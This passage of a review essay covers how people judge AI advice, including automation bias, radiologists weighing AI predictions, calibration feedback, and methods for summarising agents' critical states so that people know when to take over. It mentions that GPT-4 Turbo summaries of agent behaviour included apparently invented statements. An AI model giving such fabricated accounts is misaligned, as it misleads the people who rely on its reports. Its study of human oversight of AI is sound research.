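| Experiment | Cases to learn from | Did people see outcomes? | Problem with the confidence | Result |
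|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, first experiment | 10 | No | 10 points too high or too low on average | 23 of 84 noticed |
| Li and colleagues, second experiment | 10 | Yes, and the researchers told them about the problem | The same | 63 of 84 noticed, but accuracy did not reliably improve |
| Fregosi and colleagues | 20 | The procedure included no feedback | Misleading on 7 of 20 puzzles | Advice helped little on those puzzles |
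| Li and Steyvers | 50 | Yes, after every case | Consistently too high, too low or reversed | Most people learned to correct it |

People who don't learn the correct answers can judge an AI only by whether it agrees with them. In the city task, people working without help identified about 65% of the photographs correctly, so agreement with them is weak evidence that an AI is accurate. But a lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation, because people in the second experiment by Li and colleagues received feedback and their accuracy did not reliably improve.

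However, they had only ten cases in which to detect a small error. An AI that reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time would still get seven or fewer of ten answers right 32% of the time, so even an ideal observer could hardly have distinguished it from an AI that is right 70% of the time. The dots experiment had five times as many cases and a far clearer pattern. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time from its confidence alone. The clearer pattern may also be why feedback worked there but not in Sieck and Arkes's first experiment, where the clues were much weaker.

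The participants in the dots experiment also had no opinion of their own to defend and only the confidence score to study. At work, people have to weigh a score against their own judgement, and they may learn the outcome late or never. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can correct an AI's confidence, but weaker evidence that they will do so on the job.

Errors that come and go may do more lasting harm than consistent ones. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tested this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw an AI's answers to 60 invented questions and its confidence in each answer. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then saw the result. For one group, the AI's confidence was a good guide throughout. For another group, it was a good guide except on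 questions 11 to 15, which the AI answered wrongly with high confidence.

People earned 4.0 cents per question after the five confident errors, compared with 5.2 cents in the group that saw none. People who saw five right answers given with low confidence earned 4.2 cents. In a follow-up that varied the number of confident errors, one error had no reliable effect on the size of people's bets, but three did.

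People partly recovered from this. In the last 20 questions, those who had seen five confident errors judged the AI correctly 90% of the time, compared with 92% for people who had seen none. But they were less willing to bet on their judgement, staking an average of 5.3 cents compared with 6.8 cents. This caution cost them money, though it was understandable because they couldn't know that the confident errors were over.

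People can also recognize that an adviser is poor and still let it sway them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants discussed true and false claims with an AI assistant over several trials. They rated a consistently unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for a helpful one. But on the final trial, the unhelpful assistant still persuaded people 61% of the time, significantly more often than chance. The researchers suggest that people were less sure of their own answers on that trial, which would have made them easier to persuade.

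## Can people tell good machine advice from bad?

People who can tell a machine's good advice from its bad advice should do better with its help than they or the machine would alone. Researchers have tested this by comparing people alone, machines alone, and people using machines.

### Does the combination beat the better partner?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could average across tasks. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

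The result depended heavily on which partner was better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were the better partner, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. The kind of task also mattered. Combinations did worse than the better partner when people chose between fixed options (−0.27), but not when they created something such as text or an image (0.19, not reliably different from zero).

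One experiment in the analysis used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust a machine's answer. The bird result fits this. Siding with the AI in randomly chosen disagreements would have given a score between 73% and 81%, so people could reach 90% only by telling good advice from bad. People could have reached their 69% on the hotel reviews by siding with the AI in a random 78% of disagreements, so that result doesn't show whether they could do so.

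Synergy is also easier when people are the better partner, because they only have to improve on their own score. Advice helped people more when the AI was better than they were, by 0.74 standard deviations, but it didn't bring them up to the AI's level. The same happened with Sieck and Arkes's equation.

These averages mostly describe people making the final decision after seeing an AI's output, which was the arrangement in more than 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs that studies were more likely to be published if AI had helped people, so the 0.64 may be too high. Results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain. Outcome feedback may account for some of this, since *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports tentative evidence of higher synergy in the experiments that provided it.

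*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor to this meta-analysis, finds the same pattern in newer research. Across 1,955 results, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

People who have a machine's advice can still do much worse than the machine alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in a study of medical diagnosis by Goh and colleagues (2024), physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, physicians without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

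### Automation bias

People can do worse than a machine by rejecting its good advice, but they can also accept its bad advice and make errors they would not have made alone. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, in severe cases even despite contradictory evidence. This bias leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system didn't alert her, and errors of commission, in which she follows a wrong instruction.

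*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes the classic experiment. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on what appears to be the same study, gives the fullest figures. Eighty students operated a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do.

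The aid failed to report six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had told participants that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right, so anyone who checked them could have caught every error.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
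| Said nothing | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 follows from the other figures by subtraction.)

People with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while people without it missed 3%. They also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. The aid still improved performance overall because it was right so often, although accounts of the experiment usually stress these failures. People with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the other 12.

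Someone who always followed the aid would have got 88 events right, almost exactly as many as the participants did. The participants overlooked about five correct instructions and caught a little under half of the aid's failures.

Too much trust doesn't fully explain these errors. Participants relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated it, thinking that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it let them offload responsibility tended to follow more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66) and miss more of the events it failed to announce (0.44). They may just have wanted to save attention for tracking the target with the joystick, although people with the aid tracked it no better than those without.

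In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Neither kind of error changed reliably when people had a second crew member, were told that they must verify the aid's instructions, or saw the word "Verify" beside each one. Teaching people about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

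Professionals make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulation in which a cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire they could check. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

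### Radiologists and AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. The radiologists gave the probability that each of several conditions was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or further tests. They saw the X-ray either alone or with an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays but had no access to clinical histories.

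The researchers had no certain diagnoses, so they averaged the probabilities given by five experienced chest specialists and counted a condition as present if the average was above 50%. "Accuracy" here means agreement with these experts. By this standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's but did not become more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, and a formula that combined their unaided estimates with the AI's would have been more accurate than the AI alone.

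The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI helped when it predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. It also improved the judgements of radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that a condition was absent, and who were right more often than not. Extra information shouldn't make judgements worse on average if people use it correctly, so the radiologists must have been combining the AI's predictions with their own assessments incorrectly.

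To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model in which a radiologist's final opinion depends on two weights:

log(final odds) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(own odds)

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. Someone who combined this evidence with their own opinion correctly would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave an estimated weight of 0.26 to the AI and 0.88 to their own opinion.

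Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having a condition, and the AI's prediction is four times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. Her odds should rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. If she gives the prediction a weight of only 0.26, her odds rise to about 1.4:1, or 59%. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting automation neglect.

Neglect explains why radiologists gained little from the AI, but not why it sometimes made their judgments worse, since even a small adjustment in the right direction is an improvement. Their judgments got worse because they also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, when the two overlap because both are based on the same X-ray.

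Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives this patient a 30% chance. Taken alone, that is a reason to worry. But if the radiologist has already noticed a shadow that usually leads the AI to give 60%, then 30% is reassuring, and she should lower her estimate. A radiologist who ignores the fact that the AI's number already reflects the shadow will raise her estimate instead. According to the model, radiologists faced this kind of situation in 22.5% of assessments, and in those the AI did make them less accurate.

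Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist who hasn't seen the AI's opinion. For one common finding, they calculated that if missing it is extremely harmful, radiologists should handle about half the cases, mostly without the AI. This result depends on how radiologists currently use the AI's advice. If they combined it correctly with their own judgement, they should read many more cases with the AI's help.

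Still, 48% of the radiologists were more accurate with the AI than without it. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. But a 2026 analysis by Martin, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more. This is some of the most direct evidence that people who judge their own accuracy well also use advice well, though the finding is a correlation and may not be causal.

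Another radiology study seems to point the other way. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

These radiologists relied far too much on wrong advice, whereas those in the larger study gave advice too little weight. The designs may explain much of the difference. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish the system's credibility, and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. They also measured what happens when advice is wrong, while Agarwal and colleagues estimated the average weight radiologists gave advice across all cases. A person can give advice too little weight on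 average and still follow it when she shouldn't.

### Asking a second person instead of giving advice

If people can't judge a machine's advice well, one solution is to withhold it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who hasn't seen either answer, decides.

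Berger and colleagues compared this method with ordinary advice in ten datasets containing 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The researchers simulated the method by taking judgements that people had made without advice and calculating what every possible pair of people would have decided together with the AI.

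People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases, and the AI was right in most of these.

| When the person and the AI disagreed | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person with advice ended up with the right answer | 34% | 80% |
| Second person gave the right answer | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their own answer when it disagreed with them. They adopted correct advice in only 34% of these disagreements, but they also rejected wrong advice in 80%. A second person sided with the AI about twice as often when it was right, and also much more often when it was wrong. Using a second person would still increase the number of correct answers, because the AI disagreed with the first person and was right in 21% of all cases, but disagreed and was wrong in only 13%. Per 100 cases, the second person would add about 7.8 correct answers where the AI was right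 and lose about 4.3 where it was wrong.

That simple calculation gives a net gain of about 3.5 points. Berger and colleagues estimate a gain of 4.45 points after accounting for differences between datasets and cases. The method did better than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, although the difference could easily be due to chance in the two closest comparisons.

The gain required about a third more human judgements on average, because a second person had to decide 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. An organization could make the method more accurate by saving its best experts for the disagreements. But when the second person was a poor performer, the method was slightly less accurate than giving the first person advice.

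The second person also needs to be reasonably good at the task. People working alone identified fake hotel reviews only 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. On this task, the new method did 6 points worse than showing people the AI's answer and telling them how accurate the AI was.

The 34% figure may understate how readily people accept advice at work. In six of the ten datasets, people had already judged the same case without help and may have been reluctant to change their minds. In the other four, different people judged with and without advice, so the researchers inferred how many changed their answers by comparing the two groups.

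### A worked example

Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, an AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will both be right in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of cases. The person alone will be right in 14%, the AI alone in 24%, and neither in the remaining 6%. If the person responds to advice as people did in Berger and colleagues' data, her accuracy will be

0.56 + 0.14 × 0.80 + 0.24 × 0.34 = 75.4%.

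She does better than she would alone, but worse than the AI, and barely better than the 75% she would get by settling every disagreement with a coin toss. She is good at rejecting wrong advice, but she also rejects so much right advice that the gains and losses nearly cancel out.

If a second person settles the disagreements instead, with the success rates in the table, accuracy will be

0.56 + 0.14 × 0.47 + 0.24 × 0.71 = 79.6%.

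This is much better than advice, but still just below the AI alone because of the 47%. If the second person's errors were also independent, she would be right 70% of the time in both kinds of disagreement, and accuracy would be 82.6%. But the cases that mislead an AI tend to be hard for people too, so a second person adds less than we might expect from three independent judges.

The method doesn't always produce synergy in real data either. It narrowed the gap where people with advice had done worse than the AI alone, and increased their lead where they had done better.

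### Too little acceptance or too little discrimination?

In the example, the person might do badly because she accepts too little advice or because she can't tell which advice is right. Berger and colleagues separate these two causes with signal detection theory, which assumes that each piece of advice gives a person some impression of how sound it is. Right advice makes a better impression on average, but some wrong advice makes a better impression than some right advice. She accepts advice when her impression of it passes her threshold.

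The theory gives two measures:

*d′* = *z*(share of right advice accepted) − *z*(share of wrong advice accepted)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(share of right advice accepted) + *z*(share of wrong advice accepted)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Discrimination, *d′*, is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often. Reluctance, *c*, is positive for someone who tends to reject advice and negative for someone who tends to accept it.

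When advice contradicted people in the ten datasets, they accepted it 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These rates give a *d′* of about 0.43, which means people were poor at telling right advice from wrong, and a *c* of about 0.63, which means they were reluctant to take advice. At that *d′*, someone who saw one right and one wrong piece of advice side by side would pick the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

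We can use the same theory to ask which problem matters more in the worked example.

| How the person handles disagreements | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the ten datasets | 34% | 20% | 75.4% |
| Same discrimination, no reluctance | 59% | 41% | 78.2% |
| Same discrimination, ideal level of acceptance | 93% | 85% | 80.4% |
| Twice the discrimination, same reluctance | 42% | 15% | 78.1% |
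| Twice the discrimination, ideal level of acceptance | 85% | 58% | 82.4% |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 100% | 80.0% |

Persuading this person to accept more of the AI's advice could add up to 5 points, even if she got no better at judging it. At that maximum, she would accept nearly all of the advice and beat the AI by less than half a point. To do clearly better than the AI, she has to get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Doubling that ability adds only 2.7 points if she stays as reluctant to accept advice as before, so she also needs to accept more of it.

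The relative size of the two problems depends on the task. People were little better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews and the AI was very accurate, so they would have gained a great deal just by accepting more of its advice. When judging whether book reviews were positive or negative, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. They already accepted advice about as readily as they rejected it, so to match the method with a second person, they would have had to get much better at telling good advice from bad.

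People didn't seem to adjust their reliance on advice to their own ability. Those who were poor at a task had more to gain from accepting advice, but Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference between how they and the best performers responded to it.

A *d′* of 0.43 understates how well people resist bad advice, because it covers only disagreements with the AI and leaves out what people achieve by knowing the answer themselves. If the worked example has two possible answers, the person's final answer matches the AI's in 80% of cases where the AI is right and 44% of cases where it is wrong. Most of that difference comes from the person's first, unaided judgement. Seeing the advice adds little further ability to sort good from bad, so it can help to ask a second person for an unaided judgement too.

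### When people rarely know better than the machine

Even perfectly telling good advice from bad can't help people much if they seldom know the right answer when the machine is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured how often people do know the answer in such cases. They gave questions about science, long documents, factual claims and deception to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model, and to more than 420 people recruited online. On the main test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, while the majority answer to each question, among those who answered it, was right 49.9% of the time.

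People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Using people's answers on exactly those questions would have raised accuracy to about 78%. Xu and colleagues tried to find them by using the model's answer when it was confident and people's answers when it wasn't. This raised accuracy by 0.4 points, to 69.3%. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to where people could help.

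The researchers then focused on the questions where the model was least confident. They showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, which beat the model's 37.7% by less than one question in a test of 122. They improved by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points, not a reliable gain, on those it got wrong. They had mostly learned correct answers from the model, and they remained poor at catching its mistakes.

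## What are critical states, and does seeing them help people judge a system?

People often miss a machine's mistakes even with its answer in front of them. Another approach is to teach them about the machine beforehand, so they know when to watch it closely. This is hard with a system such as a self-driving car, which makes thousands of small choices on every trip. Most of those choices hardly matter, such as whether to speed up slightly or drift a little to the left on an empty road. But if the vehicle in front brakes hard, the car has to slow down at once.

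Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing people what a system does in its critical states, which are moments when its choice of action matters a lot, such as when a car brakes suddenly. People usually hear only a summary of a system's record, such as that a car has driven a million miles without causing an accident. Someone who had also seen the system's critical states could decide whether to use it and, if so, when to take over.

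### How to find critical states

The method applies to systems that learn by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives numerical rewards or penalties for the results. The system's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. Many systems also learn action values. The action value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and the best actions afterwards.

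Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. If a system has four actions and chooses each 25% of the time, the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four actions. If it chooses one action 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the entropy is about 0.24 bits.

Huang and colleagues give two definitions of a critical state. Under the first, a state is critical if the policy's entropy there falls below a threshold, which means that the system strongly prefers one or a few actions. Under the second, a state is critical if the value of the best action exceeds the average value of all the actions by more than a threshold *t*:

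highest *Q*(*s*, *a*) − average *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *t*

The left-hand side is the system's estimate of how much reward it would lose by picking an action at random instead of the best one. Suppose a car has four possible actions, with values of 10, 2, 1 and −1. The average is 3, so the gap between the best action and the average is 7, and the choice matters a great deal. If the values are 10, 9.9, 9.8 and 9.7, the average is 9.85 and the gap is only 0.15. Any threshold between 0.15 and 7 would make only the first state critical.

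The entropy definition works only with a suitable kind of training. A system that learns purely to maximize its reward will always take the action worth 10, even if the next best is worth 9.9. Its entropy is then zero everywhere, and every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a method that also rewards the system for acting randomly:

total reward + α × entropy

Here α sets how strongly randomness is rewarded. A system trained this way acts randomly when its choice has little effect and purposefully when its choice has a large effect. Even so, the researchers found action values more reliable than entropy in practice, because a policy can learn to raise its entropy in ways that don't affect the outcome. For example, if a simulator caps steering commands at some limit, a policy can vary its commands beyond that limit without changing the steering.

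### What critical states can reveal

A critical state is different from a known failure case, which is a situation where people have found that a system errs. Red lights are critical even for a car that stops perfectly at every one. If a car always parks slightly crooked, parking is a known failure case, though the error has little effect on anyone. People who are shown critical states therefore get no direct warning about failures, and have to find any errors themselves by comparing what they see with what they know about the task.

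People reviewing a system's critical states might find three kinds of error. The most obvious is a wrong action, such as a car driving through a red light that the system marked as critical. The second is a false alarm, in which the system marks a harmless situation as critical, such as an empty pedestrian crossing where the car stops. The third is a missing state, a situation that the person considers critical but the system does not mark as critical. For example, the display might include pedestrians on crossings but not pedestrians stepping into the road elsewhere.

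Someone who notices such errors can refuse to use the system. Huang and colleagues argue that if she uses it anyway, she will know when to intervene. She can leave it alone when little is at stake and in critical situations that she has seen it handle well, but she should take over in critical situations that were missing from the display.

### The Pong experiment

Huang and colleagues first tested how people respond to each kind of error. They recruited 72 people online and used the video game Pong, in which two players move paddles to hit a ball back and forth. In Pong, a state is critical when the ball has almost reached the player's paddle and unimportant when the ball is moving away from it.

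The researchers made up the sets of critical states themselves, so that each contained at most one error. One group saw a set without errors. Four other groups each saw a set with one error: a wrong action, a missing state, a mild false alarm or a clear false alarm. A sixth group saw no states and learned only that the policy won 95% of its games. Everyone then rated their trust in the policy and said whether they would take over from it in six situations, two of which were critical.

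Compared with people who saw the set without errors, people who saw a wrong action trusted the policy less, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for all three). False alarms and missing states had no reliable effect on these ratings. People whose sets had either of these errors tended to take over more often in the two critical situations, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.11).

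The experiment had only about 12 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Still, it is discouraging that missing states influenced people so little, because these are the situations in which people most need to take over. Viewers can see a wrong action on the screen, but they can notice a missing state only if they already have the important situations in mind.

People also took over when they had no reason to. Almost half of those who saw the set without errors did so in critical situations like the ones they had just watched the policy handle correctly. They tended to take over less often than people who knew only the 95% figure, so the display may have helped a little. However, they only had to answer yes or no, so taking over had no downside for them.

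### The driving experiment

For the main study, Huang and colleagues trained two policies to steer a simulated car past slower traffic, one for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. The better policy crashed once every 700 time steps and the worse one once every 640. The rates were close partly because the car could steer but not brake, which made many crashes unavoidable. But the worse policy also failed in a few simple situations that the better one handled.

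To choose what to show, the researchers ran each policy for 10,000 time steps and kept the 10% of states with the largest gaps in value. Many of these states were nearly identical, so the researchers sorted them into ten groups of similar states and took the most critical from each. Of the 60 participants, one group saw these ten states for each policy, another group watched a minute of ordinary driving, and a third group saw the car in randomly chosen states. All participants judged both policies.

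People who had seen the critical states were more inclined to take over from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). Neither of the other groups reliably distinguished between the two. Trust ratings showed a similar pattern, but the evidence that seeing critical states affected them was weak (p = 0.1).

The evidence on taking over is also weaker than it looks. The degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis allowed for some people being more willing than others to intervene, but otherwise treated all 840 answers (60 people, seven critical situations and two policies) as independent. People probably also differed in how strongly they reacted to a policy's quality, and if so, the true p-value is larger than 0.001.

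People who saw critical states were also less inclined than the other two groups to take over from either policy. Huang and colleagues see this as a gain in trust, but intervening less is a benefit only when the policy could handle the situation. The main analysis combined all seven critical situations, including some that the worse policy could not handle, so we can't tell whether people intervened in the right ones. The study is therefore some evidence that critical states help people tell a better system from a worse one, but not that they help people tell when either system will fail.

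### States that the system itself does not mark

The method's main weakness is that it identifies critical states from the system's own value estimates, which may be wrong. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road where there is no crossing. Braking is worth 10 and driving on is worth −100. But this situation was rare in the car's training, and the car estimates the values of its four actions at 10, 9.9, 9.8 and 9.7. The best action is only 0.15 above the average, so the state doesn't count as critical. The display therefore omits the car's most dangerous mistake, because the car hasn't learned that the situation is dangerous.

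A viewer would have to notice that pedestrians away from crossings never appeared, and then work out why. The car may not treat them as critical. But the software has room for only ten states, so it may also have left them out because it grouped them with something similar, or because none appeared during the test drive. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method demands a lot of users, who need to know the task well and guess correctly from a few examples which other states the system treats as critical.

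*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) studied how people make such guesses. Participants saw examples of a policy and then predicted its actions in states they had not seen, either on a simple grid or in a simulation of HIV treatment. The researchers chose the examples using two models of how people might reason. People might assume that the system does the same thing in similar situations, or they might infer its goal and predict its actions from that.

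People might also learn more from examples of mistakes, as pupils sometimes do in mathematics. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) describes a study that taught 39 people the policies of two simulated robots, including a taxi that chose between taking a longer route and driving through mud. Everyone watched correct demonstrations and then took practice tests. One group predicted the robot's route, a second also explained their predictions, and a third explained and corrected a wrong route, usually one that earlier learners had often predicted.

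The three groups predicted the robots' behaviour about equally well afterwards (p = 0.53), and again a day or so later among the 30 who returned (p = 0.87). Narayan concludes that explaining and correcting mistakes helps people remember a policy, because the groups given this help improved slightly between the tests while the control group got slightly worse. But these differences were not statistically reliable either, and with about a dozen people in each group, only a large effect would have shown up.

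### Showing highlights of a system's behaviour

Amir and Amir (2018) developed a similar idea in *HIGHLIGHTS* and compared it to the highlight videos that sports scouts use to assess players. Their software runs an agent, a program that acts on its own, through many simulated games and picks out the most important moments. It then shows a short clip around each one, because a single moment is hard to understand without context.

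They defined importance as the difference between the values of the best and worst actions. A later version of the method uses the difference between the best and the second best. The three measures can disagree:

| Values of the four actions | Best minus average | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 1, −1 | 7 | 11 | 8 |
| 10, 9.9, 9.8, 9.7 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 10, 9.9, 9.8, −30 | 10.1 | 40 | 0.1 |

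In the last row, three actions are fine and one is disastrous, such as swerving off a bridge. The first two measures rank this state as the most important of the three, though even a poor driver would handle it safely. The third measure rates it as unimportant, but would do the same for a state with two good actions and many tempting bad ones. Amir and Amir admit that their measure may not make sense when an agent has many possible actions, because the agent will never consider the worst one.

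They tested the clips with agents that played Ms. Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. The three agents had different amounts of training and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched five clips of each of two agents, chose one to play for them and earned 10 cents if they picked the better one.

In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of choosing correctly were 2.4 times as high with the highlights as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The early clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst. The best agent seems to have taken more risks early on, and participants thought it would soon be caught. Anyone who judges a system by watching it from the start until they run out of time could be misled in the same way.

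A second experiment, with 48 people, added a version of the software that avoids choosing similar clips. This version helped people tell apart the two weaker agents, which were hard to distinguish. People often noticed that the weakest agent got caught in one of its clips.

Participants' confidence did not reliably reflect how well they chose. In the second experiment, they chose better with the highlights than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people don't realize how much a short summary leaves out, so a poor one can seem sufficient. They also note that a weak agent's values may not pick out the moments people would consider important, and suggest combining the values of several agents.

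*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues for choosing moments by more than differences in value, and notes that earlier studies mostly measured people's impressions of an agent's skill. Most of the later experiments also tested people on comparisons, and choosing the better of two agents is easier than knowing what either will do next.

### Showing where two systems differ

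Highlights chosen separately for each agent can be a poor way to compare two good agents. Both may treat the same moments as important and act alike in them, so the clips look the same even if the agents behave differently elsewhere. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) therefore presents software that looks for disagreements. It follows one agent through a game and checks at each step what the other would have done. When the two differ, it lets the second agent play from that point for a few steps and compares the states the two agents reach.

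The software puts the two agents' estimates on the same scale, then adds them to value each end point. A disagreement is important if the agents' end points differ greatly in value. For example, it hardly matters that one agent overtakes a car on the left and the other on the right if they are soon back in the same position. People who saw the disagreements were better at identifying the superior agent than people who saw separate highlights of each agent.

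Comparing two agents can reveal a mistake that doesn't show up in one agent's own values. If one car brakes for the pedestrian and the other doesn't, the disagreement is visible even though the values of the car that didn't brake show nothing unusual. But two agents with similar training may make the same mistake, and Amitai and Amir stress that the agents' values are only estimates.

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) applied the idea to software updates. They had 280 people watch an agent collect coloured balls on a grid with lava in it and correct its moves. The software then chose a new policy that agreed with their corrections. The new policy often improved the agent but sometimes made it worse, and the researchers warned participants about this. After each of five updates, most participants saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep.

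One group saw both policies on the board where its members had made their corrections, a second saw them on a random board, and a third saw them on the board where the policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no demonstration and got every update automatically. The researchers defined the better policy as the one with the higher average score over 18 boards.

When an update had made the agent worse, people who saw the board with the largest difference rejected it 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the original board. The first group also judged good updates slightly more accurately, so they were better at telling good updates from bad, not just more suspicious of updates.

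Participants didn't seem to notice this benefit. On average, they rated their satisfaction 4.90 out of 7 with the largest difference and 4.98 with the original board, and they thought the original board showed more clearly how their corrections had changed the agent. The original board did help them judge whether a good update had improved play on that board (89.8% against 77.7%), but they learned little from this about how the agent would play elsewhere.

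This study gives stronger evidence than the driving study, partly because it was larger and participants' choices affected which agent they ended up with. Solomon and colleagues also chose the boards using the game's real scoring rules, so the method doesn't rely on the agent's own values. But outside games, there is often no agreed score for choosing situations. If a developer could reliably measure which version of a system was better in every situation, users would have less need to judge the system themselves.

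### Summaries in words

People watching clips have to find the pattern in an agent's behaviour themselves. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) used a language model to describe the pattern instead. Software turned 50 games by an agent into written descriptions of what the agent saw and did at each step, and GPT-4 Turbo summarized them. According to one summary, an agent reacted only to nearby objects and tended to follow the right-hand wall. The method draws on all the recorded behaviour and doesn't use the agent's values, but it still can't describe situations that never came up.

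Six reinforcement learning researchers checked the summaries against videos of the agents. The summaries covered about 81% of the points the researchers had made in their own descriptions, and the researchers accepted about 82% of the statements in the summaries, counting partial matches as half. Some statements were apparently invented. For example, all three researchers who assessed one agent rejected the statement that it frequently checked for walls.

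As with the software updates, the summaries people liked best were not clearly the most useful. In a study of 192 people, 75.5% thought a written summary was better than highlight clips for understanding an agent. But when participants had to pick the agent that matched a summary from three short videos, those with written summaries did not do reliably better than those with clips. For the agent that reacted only to nearby objects, the group with written summaries was significantly more confident but not reliably more accurate.

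### Decisions by AI agents

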